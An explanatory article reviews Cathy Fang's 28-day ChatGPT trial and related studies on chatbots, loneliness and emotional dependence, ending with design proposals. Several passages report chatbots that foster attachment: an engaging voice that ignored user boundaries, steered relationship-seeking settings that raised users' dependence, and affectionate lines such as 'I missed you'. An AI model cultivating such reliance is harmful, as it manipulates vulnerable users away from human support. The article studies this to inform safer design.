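# Cathy Mengying Fang on designing chatbots for emotional wellbeing

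## Fang's work and the trial behind the recommendations

Cathy Mengying Fang is a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, an interdisciplinary laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She studies how AI systems, especially conversational ones, affect behaviour, health and wellbeing. She belongs to Fluid Interfaces, computer scientist Pattie Maes's research group, and also works with Pat Pataranutaporn, a Media Lab researcher who studies people's relationships with AI. Her other projects include wearable devices that track what a person is doing and nudge their behaviour. *Mengying (Cathy) Fang*, her MIT Media Lab profile, describes this work as "proactive intervention".

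Fang's advice on chatbot design rests largely on one experiment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people through four weeks of using ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. People discuss emotional matters with general-purpose chatbots as well as with companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which are sold as friends or partners. Fang said in an interview for AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) that such conversations were becoming more common while researchers still understood little about whether they help or harm.

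The advice is for developers. A chatbot should respond to emotion enough to support the user without encouraging dependence (calibrated responsiveness), and it should adapt to the user, since some people are more prone to dependence than others. It should keep friends, family and professionals within the user's reach. Developers should check for effects on loneliness and dependence before they release a model and keep checking afterwards.

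These recommendations need different amounts of evidence. Changing how a chatbot responds makes sense only if that affects users' wellbeing. Discouraging heavy use makes much more sense if heavy use causes some of the harm than if the two only occur together. Measurement is easier to justify, because a serious possibility of harm is enough.

### How the trial worked

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. For 28 days, participants used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, and were asked to spend at least five minutes a day on it. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to talk about anything, personal topics or non-personal topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per person per day.

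About 61% of those who enrolled are missing from the results. Drop-out on this scale can undo the benefit of random assignment if it differs between groups. For example, if people who disliked the neutral voice gave up early, those who stayed in that group would be easier to please than those who began in it, and comparing them with the text group would no longer be fair. Even if drop-out was similar across groups, the results cover only people willing to keep up a daily task for a month.

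The trial had four psychosocial outcomes (effects on a person's feelings and social life), and participants answered a standard questionnaire for each. The last column of the table gives each outcome's association with daily use, from the March 2025 version of the paper.

| Outcome | What the questionnaire covers | Range of scores | Difference per standard deviation of daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
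| Loneliness | Feeling isolated or left out (eight questions) | 1 to 4 | +0.03 |
| Socialization | Contact with family and friends (six questions) | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it (nine questions) | 1 to 5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life (eleven questions) | 1 to 5 | +0.04 |

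Loneliness and socialization can change independently, since a person can see relatives every week and still feel alone. Fang told AI Frontiers that people who play games or use social media still interact with other people through the platform, whereas with a chatbot "You're in your own little bubble." A chatbot user might feel less lonely and, as a result, see fewer people.

OpenAI took part in this study of its own product. Four of the eleven authors (Jason Phang, Michael Lampe, Lama Ahmad and Sandhini Agarwal) were at OpenAI and the other seven were at MIT. OpenAI says the Media Lab team conducted the trial, with approval from an ethics board and a design registered in advance. OpenAI's staff analysed how people use the platform, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) covers both halves of the project. Registering the design in advance gives some protection,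 because it leaves less room to pick the most convenient analysis once the data are in. The company's interests are easier to see in the framing. The joint project statement, MIT Media Lab's *How AI Chatbots Affect Our Social and Emotional Wellbeing*, attributes differences in outcome to the model's behaviour, how people choose to use it, and their circumstances. That is a fair reading of the data, and it also places part of the responsibility on the user.

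### How large the usage results are

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for. The lightest user averaged 1.01 minutes and the heaviest 27.65. "Heavy use" in this trial therefore means less than half an hour a day, much less than spending whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

To relate use to outcomes, the team fitted a regression for each of the four measures. In simplified form it was:

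final score = a + b × starting score + c × daily use + terms for the assigned conditions

The researchers standardized daily use, expressing it in standard deviations, a measure of how far people typically are from the average. The coefficient c is the difference in final score associated with one extra standard deviation of use, among people with the same starting score.

For emotional dependence, c was 0.10. If two people began the month equally dependent on the chatbot, and one then used it for an average amount of time while the other used it for one standard deviation more, the model predicts that the second would finish a tenth of a point higher on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is an average over nine questions, so this is about the difference made by answering one question one step higher. The loneliness coefficient of 0.03 equals about a quarter of a step on one question out of eight.

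All four coefficients are small and in the direction of worse outcomes for the user. A few people could have fared much worse than the rest without changing the averages much, but these figures are not evidence that anyone did.

### The March and October versions

Fang and colleagues released the paper in March 2025 and revised it in October, and the abstracts of the two versions support quite different advice. In March they reported that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. They also reported that the type of conversation made a difference and that heavier use was associated with worse scores on all four outcomes.

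In the October abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, even though the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions. They still find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. They also still find associations with personal characteristics such as trust in the chatbot. The abstract doesn't include sizes for any of these results, so the coefficients in the table come from the March analysis.

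A developer reading the March abstract could have concluded that moderate users would do better with voice than with text. The revision removes the basis for that conclusion, though the form of a chatbot may still make a difference. With about 327 people per modality, a simple comparison of two groups will reliably detect a gap of around a fifth of a standard deviation, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. The trial could easily have missed smaller effects, which might still matter across the very large number of people who use ChatGPT. It does make it unlikely that switching between these particular versions has a large effect on the average user within a month.

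The earlier version is still in circulation. 404 Media quoted the March abstract in a later report on chatbots and loneliness. In April 2026, the Media Lab's page for the paper had the revised abstract and named no journal.

### Assigned conditions and chosen use

Because participants were randomly assigned a modality and a conversation type, the trial could have shown that either one caused a difference in outcomes. People given the engaging voice should have resembled those given text in temperament, friendships and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a clear difference between the groups at the end would have been caused by the voice. OpenAI says the purpose of the trial was to find out how platform features and types of use affect people.

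The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for five minutes a day, but participants decided for themselves whether to use it for less time or more. Those who used it more may have differed from the others from the beginning. Fang raised this problem with AI Frontiers: does loneliness drive people to use the chatbot more, or "does an increase in usage cause more loneliness?" She said follow-up research would have to look into it. Something else could also increase both usage and loneliness. For example, a participant who lost a job in the second week might have had more free time, more to talk about and more reason to feel alone, and would appear in the data as a heavy user who became lonelier.

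The trial's most durable finding is thus the one that its design was least suited to explain.

Dunigan Folk and colleagues tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for twelve months. They found that greater chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation later on, and that isolation predicted greater use. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, only the second link held up. Folk told 404 Media that the pattern suggests a feedback loop but advised against calling it a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could be causing both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Knowing which came first narrows the possible explanations but doesn't rule out such causes as random assignment would. A direct test would randomly assign people to, say, five or thirty minutes of chatbot use a day.

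### The published critique

Five outside researchers proposed that test in May 2025, in a medical journal critique of the March version. Their main objection was that the most frequent users had probably been lonelier or more distressed to start with. They thought this much more plausible than some five minutes of chat a day making a person lonely. They also objected that the strongest interaction they found in one of the paper's main analyses had a coefficient of 0.05, which they considered too small to mean much in practice.

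Part of their case is statistical, and this part is weaker. They argued that the team should have modelled the change in each score instead of the final score, since a very lonely person who improves a great deal may still finish lonelier than most. But the regression already includes the starting score. Subtract it from both sides of the equation above and the result is:

change in score = a + (b − 1) × starting score + c × daily use + terms for the assigned conditions

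The usage coefficient c is the same in both versions. A model of change that left out the starting score would give a different figure, though probably only slightly different for loneliness, where b was 0.877, close to 1. In both versions, heavy users may still have differed from lighter users in ways the starting score misses. A short questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, so people with equal starting scores may not have been equally lonely, and neither version can account for a bad month that began after the first questionnaire.

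The critics also argued that the non-personal group would have made a cleaner baseline than the open-ended group Fang and colleagues used, whose participants could talk about personal matters if they wished. They added that the non-personal group seemed, if anything, to do slightly worse than the personal one on three of the four outcomes, which would be unexpected if intimate conversation with a chatbot were the source of harm.

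The critics thought the main result was that participants were on average less lonely after the study, especially those with the engaging voice. That conclusion has also held up poorly. The October abstract does not mention the critique, but it reports no significant effect of any condition, so the engaging voice no longer has a demonstrated benefit. On the critics' other main point, they and the revised paper are closer than they may seem, because the paper's finding about people who "voluntarily" used the chatbot more concerns how much they chose to use it. The critics also said that their argument did not show chatbots to be safe.

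### What a group without a chatbot would add

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so a fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could have come from the chatbot, the time of year, the routine of a daily task, or people signing up when they were especially lonely and then recovering as they would have anyway. Fang told AI Frontiers that future studies could benefit from a comparison group that does not use AI.

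Two other trials included a comparison group that wasn't assigned to use a chatbot, and their results differed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on social health. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on a much larger experiment from CESifo, an economic research network in Munich, with 12,365 French adults. Half of them held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. Participants thought the conversations went better than they would have with a human, but the researchers concluded that they may leave people lonelier.

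The two results are compatible. With around 90 people in each group, the smaller trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, while the French one could detect a difference of about 0.05. The smaller trial would therefore usually miss a small harmful effect that the French one would detect. The French experiment is also better evidence on Fang's question about direction, because the researchers decided who would talk to a chatbot. It doesn't show how much of the effect is due to AI. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so part of the effect might come from spending time each day going over one's personal life, regardless of the listener.

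Fang's trial also lasted only four weeks, which is short for a habit of dependence to form or for friendships to lapse. It covered adults in the United States and one general-purpose product, so it provides little evidence about teenagers or about companion chatbots, whose makers design them for attachment. Pataranutaporn warned in Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* against concluding from the research that chatbots in general are good or bad for people. Fang has said she would like a follow-up study to focus more closely on vulnerable users, by screening beforehand for people with severe loneliness or depression.

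## Adjusting emotional responses to the user

The idea of calibrated responsiveness comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the March version of the trial paper. It also requires that the chatbot not replace human relationships. Fang and colleagues call for more research on whether a chatbot that achieved this would improve people's wellbeing, so the principle is partly a hypothesis.

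A chatbot can be too cold, or warm in a way that builds reliance. Suppose a user writes that they haven't spoken to anyone all weekend. A list of local clubs that ignores how the weekend felt would be cold. "I missed you too, and I'm always here" would be comforting, but it would also make the chatbot easier to turn to next time than a friend who might be busy. A chatbot with calibrated responsiveness would acknowledge the feeling and help with it without presenting itself as a substitute for company.

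### How the three versions behaved

Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for both problems in the trial's conversations. The text chatbot responded empathetically in 47.43% of its messages, the engaging voice in 42.74% and the neutral voice in 28.52%. The neutral voice also failed more often than the engaging voice to offer support (12.56% against 8.26%). The engaging voice, however, ignored boundaries in 14.19% of messages, compared with 3.22% for text.

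The neutral voice was thus the coldest of the three, and the engaging voice overstepped far more often than text did. But text was also the most empathetic. If empathy and overstepping always came together, text should have had more of both, so a developer may be able to reduce one without losing the other. (Text replies may simply have been longer, which would leave more room for an empathetic phrase.)

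The researchers assigned modality at random, so it's reasonable to think it caused these differences in behaviour. It's much less clear that the differences affected anyone's wellbeing, because Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of modality in the October revision.

One possible reason is that the differences were small in absolute terms. If half of the roughly 11 daily messages per person came from the chatbot, a text user received about 2.6 empathetic messages a day and a neutral-voice user about 1.6. One extra empathetic message a day may not change a person's loneliness much in a month. Another possibility is that the engaging voice's empathy helped some users while its disregard for boundaries harmed others. The percentages show what a developer can change, but not which version is better for users.

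### Varying the warmth directly

A trial that changed only the chatbot's manner would be a better test. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran one with 2,028 adults in the UK. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, and added some multiple of it as the model ran:

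steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

At λ = 0 the model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking: it jokes, simulates emotion, claims lived experience and acts personally invested in the user. At −1 it is cold and formal. Each participant talked to the model at one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy.

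The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking setting (λ above 0) with those who had a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0).

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0 to 100) | +7.40 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.22, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0 to 100) | +6.04 |
| Feeling understood by it (0 to 100) | +10.34 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.83 |
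| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

Users became more attached to the warmer, relationship-seeking settings without finding them more useful. These effects are socioaffective, meaning they arise from how a user relates to the chatbot socially and emotionally, not only from the information it gives. The warmer settings were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

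Over the month, about 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a signal of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. This is a statistical pattern in weekly ratings, not a clinical diagnosis, but the estimates come from random assignment, unlike the usage results in Fang's trial.

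The trial gives reason to doubt that calibrated responsiveness means choosing a moderate amount of warmth, because attachment peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting, λ = 0.5. The highest setting put people off somewhat. Users also found the moderate setting most engaging, so a developer who adjusts a model until users like it best may choose the setting that makes them most attached. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28.

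The coldest setting, λ = −1, also had a drawback. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot if they wished. Of those who did so at this setting, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. If the groups were about equal in size, the 15.8% represents only a couple of dozen people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The trial's wellbeing results agree with those in the October revision of Fang's paper. The trial's confidence intervals suggest that warmth is unlikely to change emotional or social health by more than about 0.1 standard deviations within a month, a tighter limit than Fang's trial could set. The case for restraint therefore depends on whether attachment does harm later, which a four-week trial can't settle. But restraint also seems to sacrifice little, since the reserved settings were about as helpful.

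The steering vector changed simulated emotion, humour, self-disclosure and personal interest all at once, so the trial doesn't show how to keep the empathy and drop the rest. A developer who removes claims of lived experience but still acknowledges the user's feelings is making a sensible guess about which of these traits matters.

### The four interaction patterns

The right response may also depend on who is using the chatbot. In the March paper, Fang and colleagues describe four patterns of interaction, each of which they connect with particular outcomes:

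- **Socially vulnerable:** high loneliness and low socialization.
- **Technology-dependent:** high emotional dependence and problematic use.
- **Dispassionate:** low loneliness and high socialization.
- **Casual:** low emotional dependence and little problematic use.

They propose that developers look for signs of the two riskier patterns. People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached to others were lonelier at the end of the month. People who trusted the chatbot more, or who had used a companion chatbot before, were more dependent on it. The October abstract links dependence and problematic use with trust and also with social attraction, which is roughly how much a person would like the chatbot as a friend.

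Fang and colleagues tested each sign against the outcomes separately. They did not sort participants into four groups and compare them, so the four patterns are not four types of person. Trust and past companion use might both predict dependence because they occur in the same people, in which case knowing about past companion use adds little to knowing about trust. Some signs may also be consequences of the outcomes they predict. For example, someone who has come to rely on a chatbot has reason to trust it.

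For now, the patterns are best used as a list of things to ask about in research, because they are not yet a tested screening tool. To build one, researchers would have to combine the signs into a score, choose a cut-off and check how many new users it identified correctly.

Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day companion chatbot trial gives some support to the socially vulnerable pattern. People with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, which suggests that the same simulated emotion could mean more to a lonely user than to someone who only wants help with a spreadsheet.

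### Confiding in companion chatbots

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when people confide in AI companions. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. They released the study as a preprint, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026.

About 12% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. They reported lower wellbeing than people who used chatbots just as intensively for other reasons. The difference was larger among people more willing to disclose personal matters. Each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure was associated with a wellbeing score 0.30 lower for people seeking companionship and 0.08 higher for everyone else.

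The researchers surveyed everyone only once, and people in distress have more to confide, so this result doesn't show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. Among the conversations where users disclosed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. The result also depends on only about 130 people. When the researchers instead identified companionship by how users described the relationship, about half the sample qualified, and the link with self-disclosure was no longer significant.

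Kirk and colleagues did randomly assign conversation topics, though with a general-purpose model. Participants assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy (by 8.61 points out of 100), and their emotional health at the end was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations). They were no better or worse off than people who had only one conversation all month, although the researchers did not randomize that comparison. So a month of daily conversations about feelings seems to have increased reliance without lasting benefit. A chatbot should still respond well when a user confides in it, but these results give little reason to prompt users to reveal more.

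Press coverage of the companion study may also lead developers to look for the wrong users. According to Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. In the preprint's main regression on this point, however, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing overall, and the association was stronger for people with fewer close ties (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size and 0.14 at one standard deviation above it). Zhang and colleagues did find that people with fewer ties were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and they found no sign that this made up for the missing friends.

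Intensity in that survey includes how proud people are of using chatbots and how attached they feel, so it differs from the minutes per day in Fang's trial. Still, why people use chatbots seems more closely related to their wellbeing than how much they use them.

### Wrong flags and privacy

Developers can't easily observe why someone uses a chatbot. Only 12% of the Character.AI users named companionship as their main purpose, yet 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot, so a system that asked users why they had come would miss many who treat it as a companion. Relying on their messages instead would wrongly include other users, because 68.0% of the donated sessions contained romantic roleplay and 30.7% contained dark or risky roleplay. Some of that roleplay is fiction, and the wording alone may not distinguish it from sincere messages.

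Even an accurate detector would produce many wrong flags if serious dependence is uncommon. In an invented example, 20,000 of a million users are becoming seriously dependent. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 16,000 people. If it also wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, that adds 98,000 people, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on how the chatbot responds to it. If the chatbot only drops phrases like "I missed you", the user loses almost nothing. If it turns distant or cuts off the conversation, it could hurt someone who was merely talking through a bad week. Because the signs are so uncertain, a developer should start with changes that would be acceptable for any user.

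Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, OpenAI's researchers ran an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations in what they describe as a privacy-preserving way. But they were studying users in general. Adjusting a chatbot to one person requires information about that person, and spotting a change over several weeks requires some record of their emotional life. That record would be sensitive. Kirk and colleagues found high self-disclosure at every setting, including the cold ones. A chatbot that responded only to the current conversation would need no emotional profile, but it would miss slow changes.

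### An invented case

Maya, an invented user, has just moved to a new city and uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan a budget and find cheap recipes. She shows no sign of either risky pattern at this stage, so the chatbot can follow the advice by simply giving friendly, useful answers.

In the third week she asks how to halve a recipe and adds that there's nobody to cook for any more. A cold chatbot would only halve the quantities. One that builds reliance might say it loves their evenings together. A calibrated chatbot would halve the quantities, say that cooking for one after a move can feel lonely, and let her decide whether to say more.

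By the eighth week, Maya talks to the chatbot about loneliness for an hour every night. That is more than twice the daily average of the heaviest user in Fang's trial, so any advice for her goes well beyond the data. The chatbot should still take her feelings seriously, since coldness would hurt most now. It should avoid saying that it missed her or needs her, and it should encourage her relationships with other people. Her long sessions and choice of topic are reasons for care, but they don't show that the chatbot is making her lonelier, and it might be helping her through a hard winter.

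### More distance as use grows

For someone like Maya, Fang and colleagues also propose in the March paper that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, to stop a habit from deepening. However, the same paper associates more distant chatbots with worse outcomes among heavy users, the very people who would get them under this proposal. The early advantage of voice over text also faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice, which was the least empathetic version.

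The evidence on both sides of this conflict is weak. The finding about heavy users comes from the March analysis and, like the trial's other usage results, doesn't show cause and effect. The trial didn't test the proposal, because each participant had the same version throughout and no chatbot became more reserved as someone's use increased.

Part of the conflict disappears if "distance" is defined more narrowly. The neutral voice was distant partly because it didn't offer support. A chatbot could instead keep its distance by not simulating affection or making claims about its own life, and still support a user who is upset.

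A chatbot that was affectionate in March and reserved in May might seem to have lost interest just when the user relied on it most. Kirk and colleagues kept each person's setting fixed, so they did not test a change like this either, but their results suggest an alternative. Participants found the relationship-avoiding settings slightly more engaging with each session, while the relationship-seeking ones became less engaging. A chatbot that is mildly reserved from the first day would have less warmth to withdraw later, and users may come to like it more.

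A usage limit is a blunter way of creating distance. Stanford HAI reports that Zhang and Zhao are considering limits, among other interventions. A limit applied to everyone would also restrict the many intensive users who reported higher wellbeing in Zhang and Zhao's survey.

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning heavy chatbot users to a chatbot that stays warm, one that grows more distant, or one that is mildly reserved throughout. Until someone runs that trial, there is better support for keeping a chatbot mildly reserved from the start than for having it gradually withdraw.

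## Keeping human support within reach

A mildly reserved chatbot may leave its users less attached to it, but it doesn't give them anyone else to talk to. The main proposals for keeping other people in a user's life come from *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, a June 2026 policy paper by Shi, Fang and colleagues. Its corresponding authors are Yaoxi Shi of Imperial College Business School and Amit Goldenberg of Harvard Business School. Fang is second author and helped conceive and draft it, so the proposals are the group's, not hers alone.

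Fang pointed out to AI Frontiers that games and social media at least keep their users in touch with other people. Someone may make a friend during an extra hour of an online game but won't meet anybody during an extra hour with ChatGPT, so human contact has to come from outside the conversation. However, many games are solitary, and people can be lonely on social media too.

### How support begins during a task

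Shi and colleagues' first claim is that people often receive emotional support from a chatbot without seeking it (incidental emotional support). For example, a patient asks ChatGPT to list questions for a doctor's appointment and mentions being frightened of the results. The chatbot writes the list and responds kindly to the fear. Shi and colleagues compare this to a friendship at work that begins with a shared task and later becomes personal.

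They cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. The analysis shows how some attachments began, but not how often ordinary tasks lead to emotional conversations. They also cite a survey in which about 25% of US users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that about 3% of conversations on ChatGPT and Claude involve it. The two figures are compatible if many people use AI this way occasionally. Neither figure shows how much of this support people had set out to find.

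Asking users why they use a chatbot wouldn't answer the question either. Few of the Character.AI users in Zhang and Zhao's survey named companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but PhillyVoice reports that users sought emotional and social support in more than 80% of the transcripts the team reviewed.

### Choosing AI again

The second claim, path dependence, is that a good experience with AI makes people more likely to choose it next time. The night before the appointment, the patient might remember the chatbot's kind replies and turn to it instead of phoning a sister.

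The best test of this is in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group and Guy Laban, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University. The researchers asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to message one or the other for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

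People rated the AI conversation more highly than a human one mainly if they had wanted to talk to an AI. But even those who had wanted a human were more likely to choose AI later if they had been given an AI.

Most of the change in preference was towards people. The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one beforehand, and that share barely changed afterwards. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Some of this change may have happened anyway, since there was no group without a conversation, and participants answered straight after a single chat. Still, the experiments suggest that path dependence can also work in favour of human contact.

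### Preferences in the 28-day trial

Fang's 981-person trial provides evidence over a longer period. At the start and end, participants were asked separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal issues with, and they could say yes to both. The June paper gives the changes as percentages, but they are percentage points.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
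|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% (+11.6) | 82.6% → 72.3% (−10.3) |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% (+9.5) | 80.5% → 75.1% (−5.4) |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% (−1.2) | 83.1% → 81.6% (−1.5) |

Most people in every group would still choose a human at the end. Preference for AI rose significantly more in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Preference for humans fell significantly more than in the non-personal group only among people who had personal conversations, so the 5.4-point drop after open-ended conversations is weaker evidence than it looks.

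Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group and only 9.6% in the open-ended group, yet preference for AI rose by almost the same amount in both. Perhaps a few good experiences are enough to raise it. The open-ended group came closest to everyday use, though its participants were still chatting because a study had asked them to. The trial didn't test support that arises in the middle of a task.

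The groups also differed at the start, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each, random assignment would rarely produce so large a gap. The figures include only people who finished, so the gap may have arisen because the assigned topic influenced who dropped out. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference for AI, but that doesn't remove other differences between the people who stayed.

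Fang and colleagues report in the October revision that socialization didn't change significantly. The preference results don't contradict this, because a person can become willing to discuss a family argument with ChatGPT and still see the family just as often. But the null result makes the shift in preferences less alarming, since socialization is the trial's closest measure of what people actually did with friends and family.

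Preferences may change first and friendships suffer later. To find out, researchers would have to spend more than a month tracking whom people actually turn to, and include a group without a chatbot. They would still have to show that the shift does harm, because a friendship may be no worse off if a person takes small worries to a chatbot and serious ones to the friend.

### People with nobody to ask

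Whether AI support replaces human support depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Someone awake at three in the morning with no close friends may have nobody else to talk to. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions, found that users saw chatbots as a place to put feelings into words and try out ways of coping without fear of a bad reaction. Some users could later take what they had practised to a friend. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, has said the company's companions should help people build new connections. Users in the online discussions also worried about dependence, and the study warns that relying on AI could delay professional care.

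The null result from Guingrich and Graziano counts against the idea that companion chatbots quickly displace friends, but a chatbot may not provide what a lonely person lacks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 first-semester students who spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune that talking to a chatbot doesn't give people the sense of being known by another person.

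A large British trial suggests that occasional chatbot use has little lasting effect on wellbeing, good or bad. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships or about their hobbies. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group just after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. At that point, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no difference between groups.

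One session of advice therefore had no lasting benefit over chatting about hobbies and did no measurable harm. This is reassuring about the patient with the list of questions, but much less so about someone who talks to a chatbot every night. The sample wasn't clinical, the researchers blocked potentially harmful replies, and they did not ask whom participants would confide in next.

### Warnings and notices

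Shi and colleagues propose two kinds of notice for chatbot users. When someone starts using a chatbot, the company would warn that conversations may come to include emotional support, that this may reduce the user's preference for human connection, and that AI is no substitute for it. Later, the chatbot would notify the user when a task turned into emotional support. Both notices are meant to make users aware of the change so that they can make a deliberate choice about it.

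The warning is easy to add, but users would see it weeks or months before it mattered. Luettgau and colleagues told participants to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, and about three-quarters still followed the advice. They did not include a group without this instruction, so the instruction may have had some effect, but the chatbot clearly still had a great deal of influence.

The notice would come at a more useful but riskier moment. The chatbot would have to recognise the change, and the notice would interrupt people just after they had said something painful. If Maya remarked that she had nobody to cook for and received a notice about emotional support, she might reasonably conclude that she had said something wrong.

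Shi and colleagues cite no trial of either message. The closest debate is about reminders that a chatbot isn't human. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that such reminders may be ineffective, or may worsen distress in people who are already isolated (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They also think a reminder could lead people to disclose more (WUWM, 2026), even though conversations with a chatbot lack the legal protection of those with a doctor or lawyer.

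These are arguments rather than trial results, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo themselves call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026). A notice that a conversation has become emotional also differs from a reminder that the chatbot is not human. But the experiments with strangers give another reason to expect little from disclosure alone. Participants knew before they started whether they would be talking to an AI, and the partner still affected whom they chose next.

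### Prompts to contact other people

Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to occasionally encourage users to share the same concern with a friend, a relative or a mental health professional. This suggestion bears most directly on the problem because it could lead to a conversation with a person.

Indirect evidence suggests that such a conversation would be worth having. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, fear of judgement was one of the main reasons people preferred AI, but those who talked to a stranger found the stranger far less judgmental than they had expected (by about one standard deviation). Participants in the British trial also reported acting on chatbots' suggestions. Neither study tested whether a prompt gets someone to call a friend.

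In the 28-day trial, participants whose chatbot more often provided support resources were more likely to prefer AI at the end and less likely to prefer a human. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot probably offered resources most often to people who were already confiding in it. Still, the finding is no evidence that simply mentioning other sources of help leads people to use them.

A prompt may also conflict with the person's reason for choosing a chatbot. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for support. Most of them already had professional care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people, so a chatbot that told them to talk to someone would be suggesting what they had decided against. Participants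 with more serious conditions were also less keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis. This suggests that many people will ignore or resent a standard crisis message, though referrals may still be right, since people in danger may not want the help they need.

A better prompt would make contact easier. For Maya, "Have you considered talking to a friend?" would mostly remind her that her friends are far away. The chatbot could instead ask whether she missed anyone in her old city and offer to help write to them. If she said she didn't want to bother anyone, it could take that worry seriously and suggest a short message that didn't ask for much. Someone with nobody to contact would need a different suggestion, such as a local group or a helpline. The chatbot should keep supporting the user in all these cases, because a prompt that ends the conversation may feel like a rejection.

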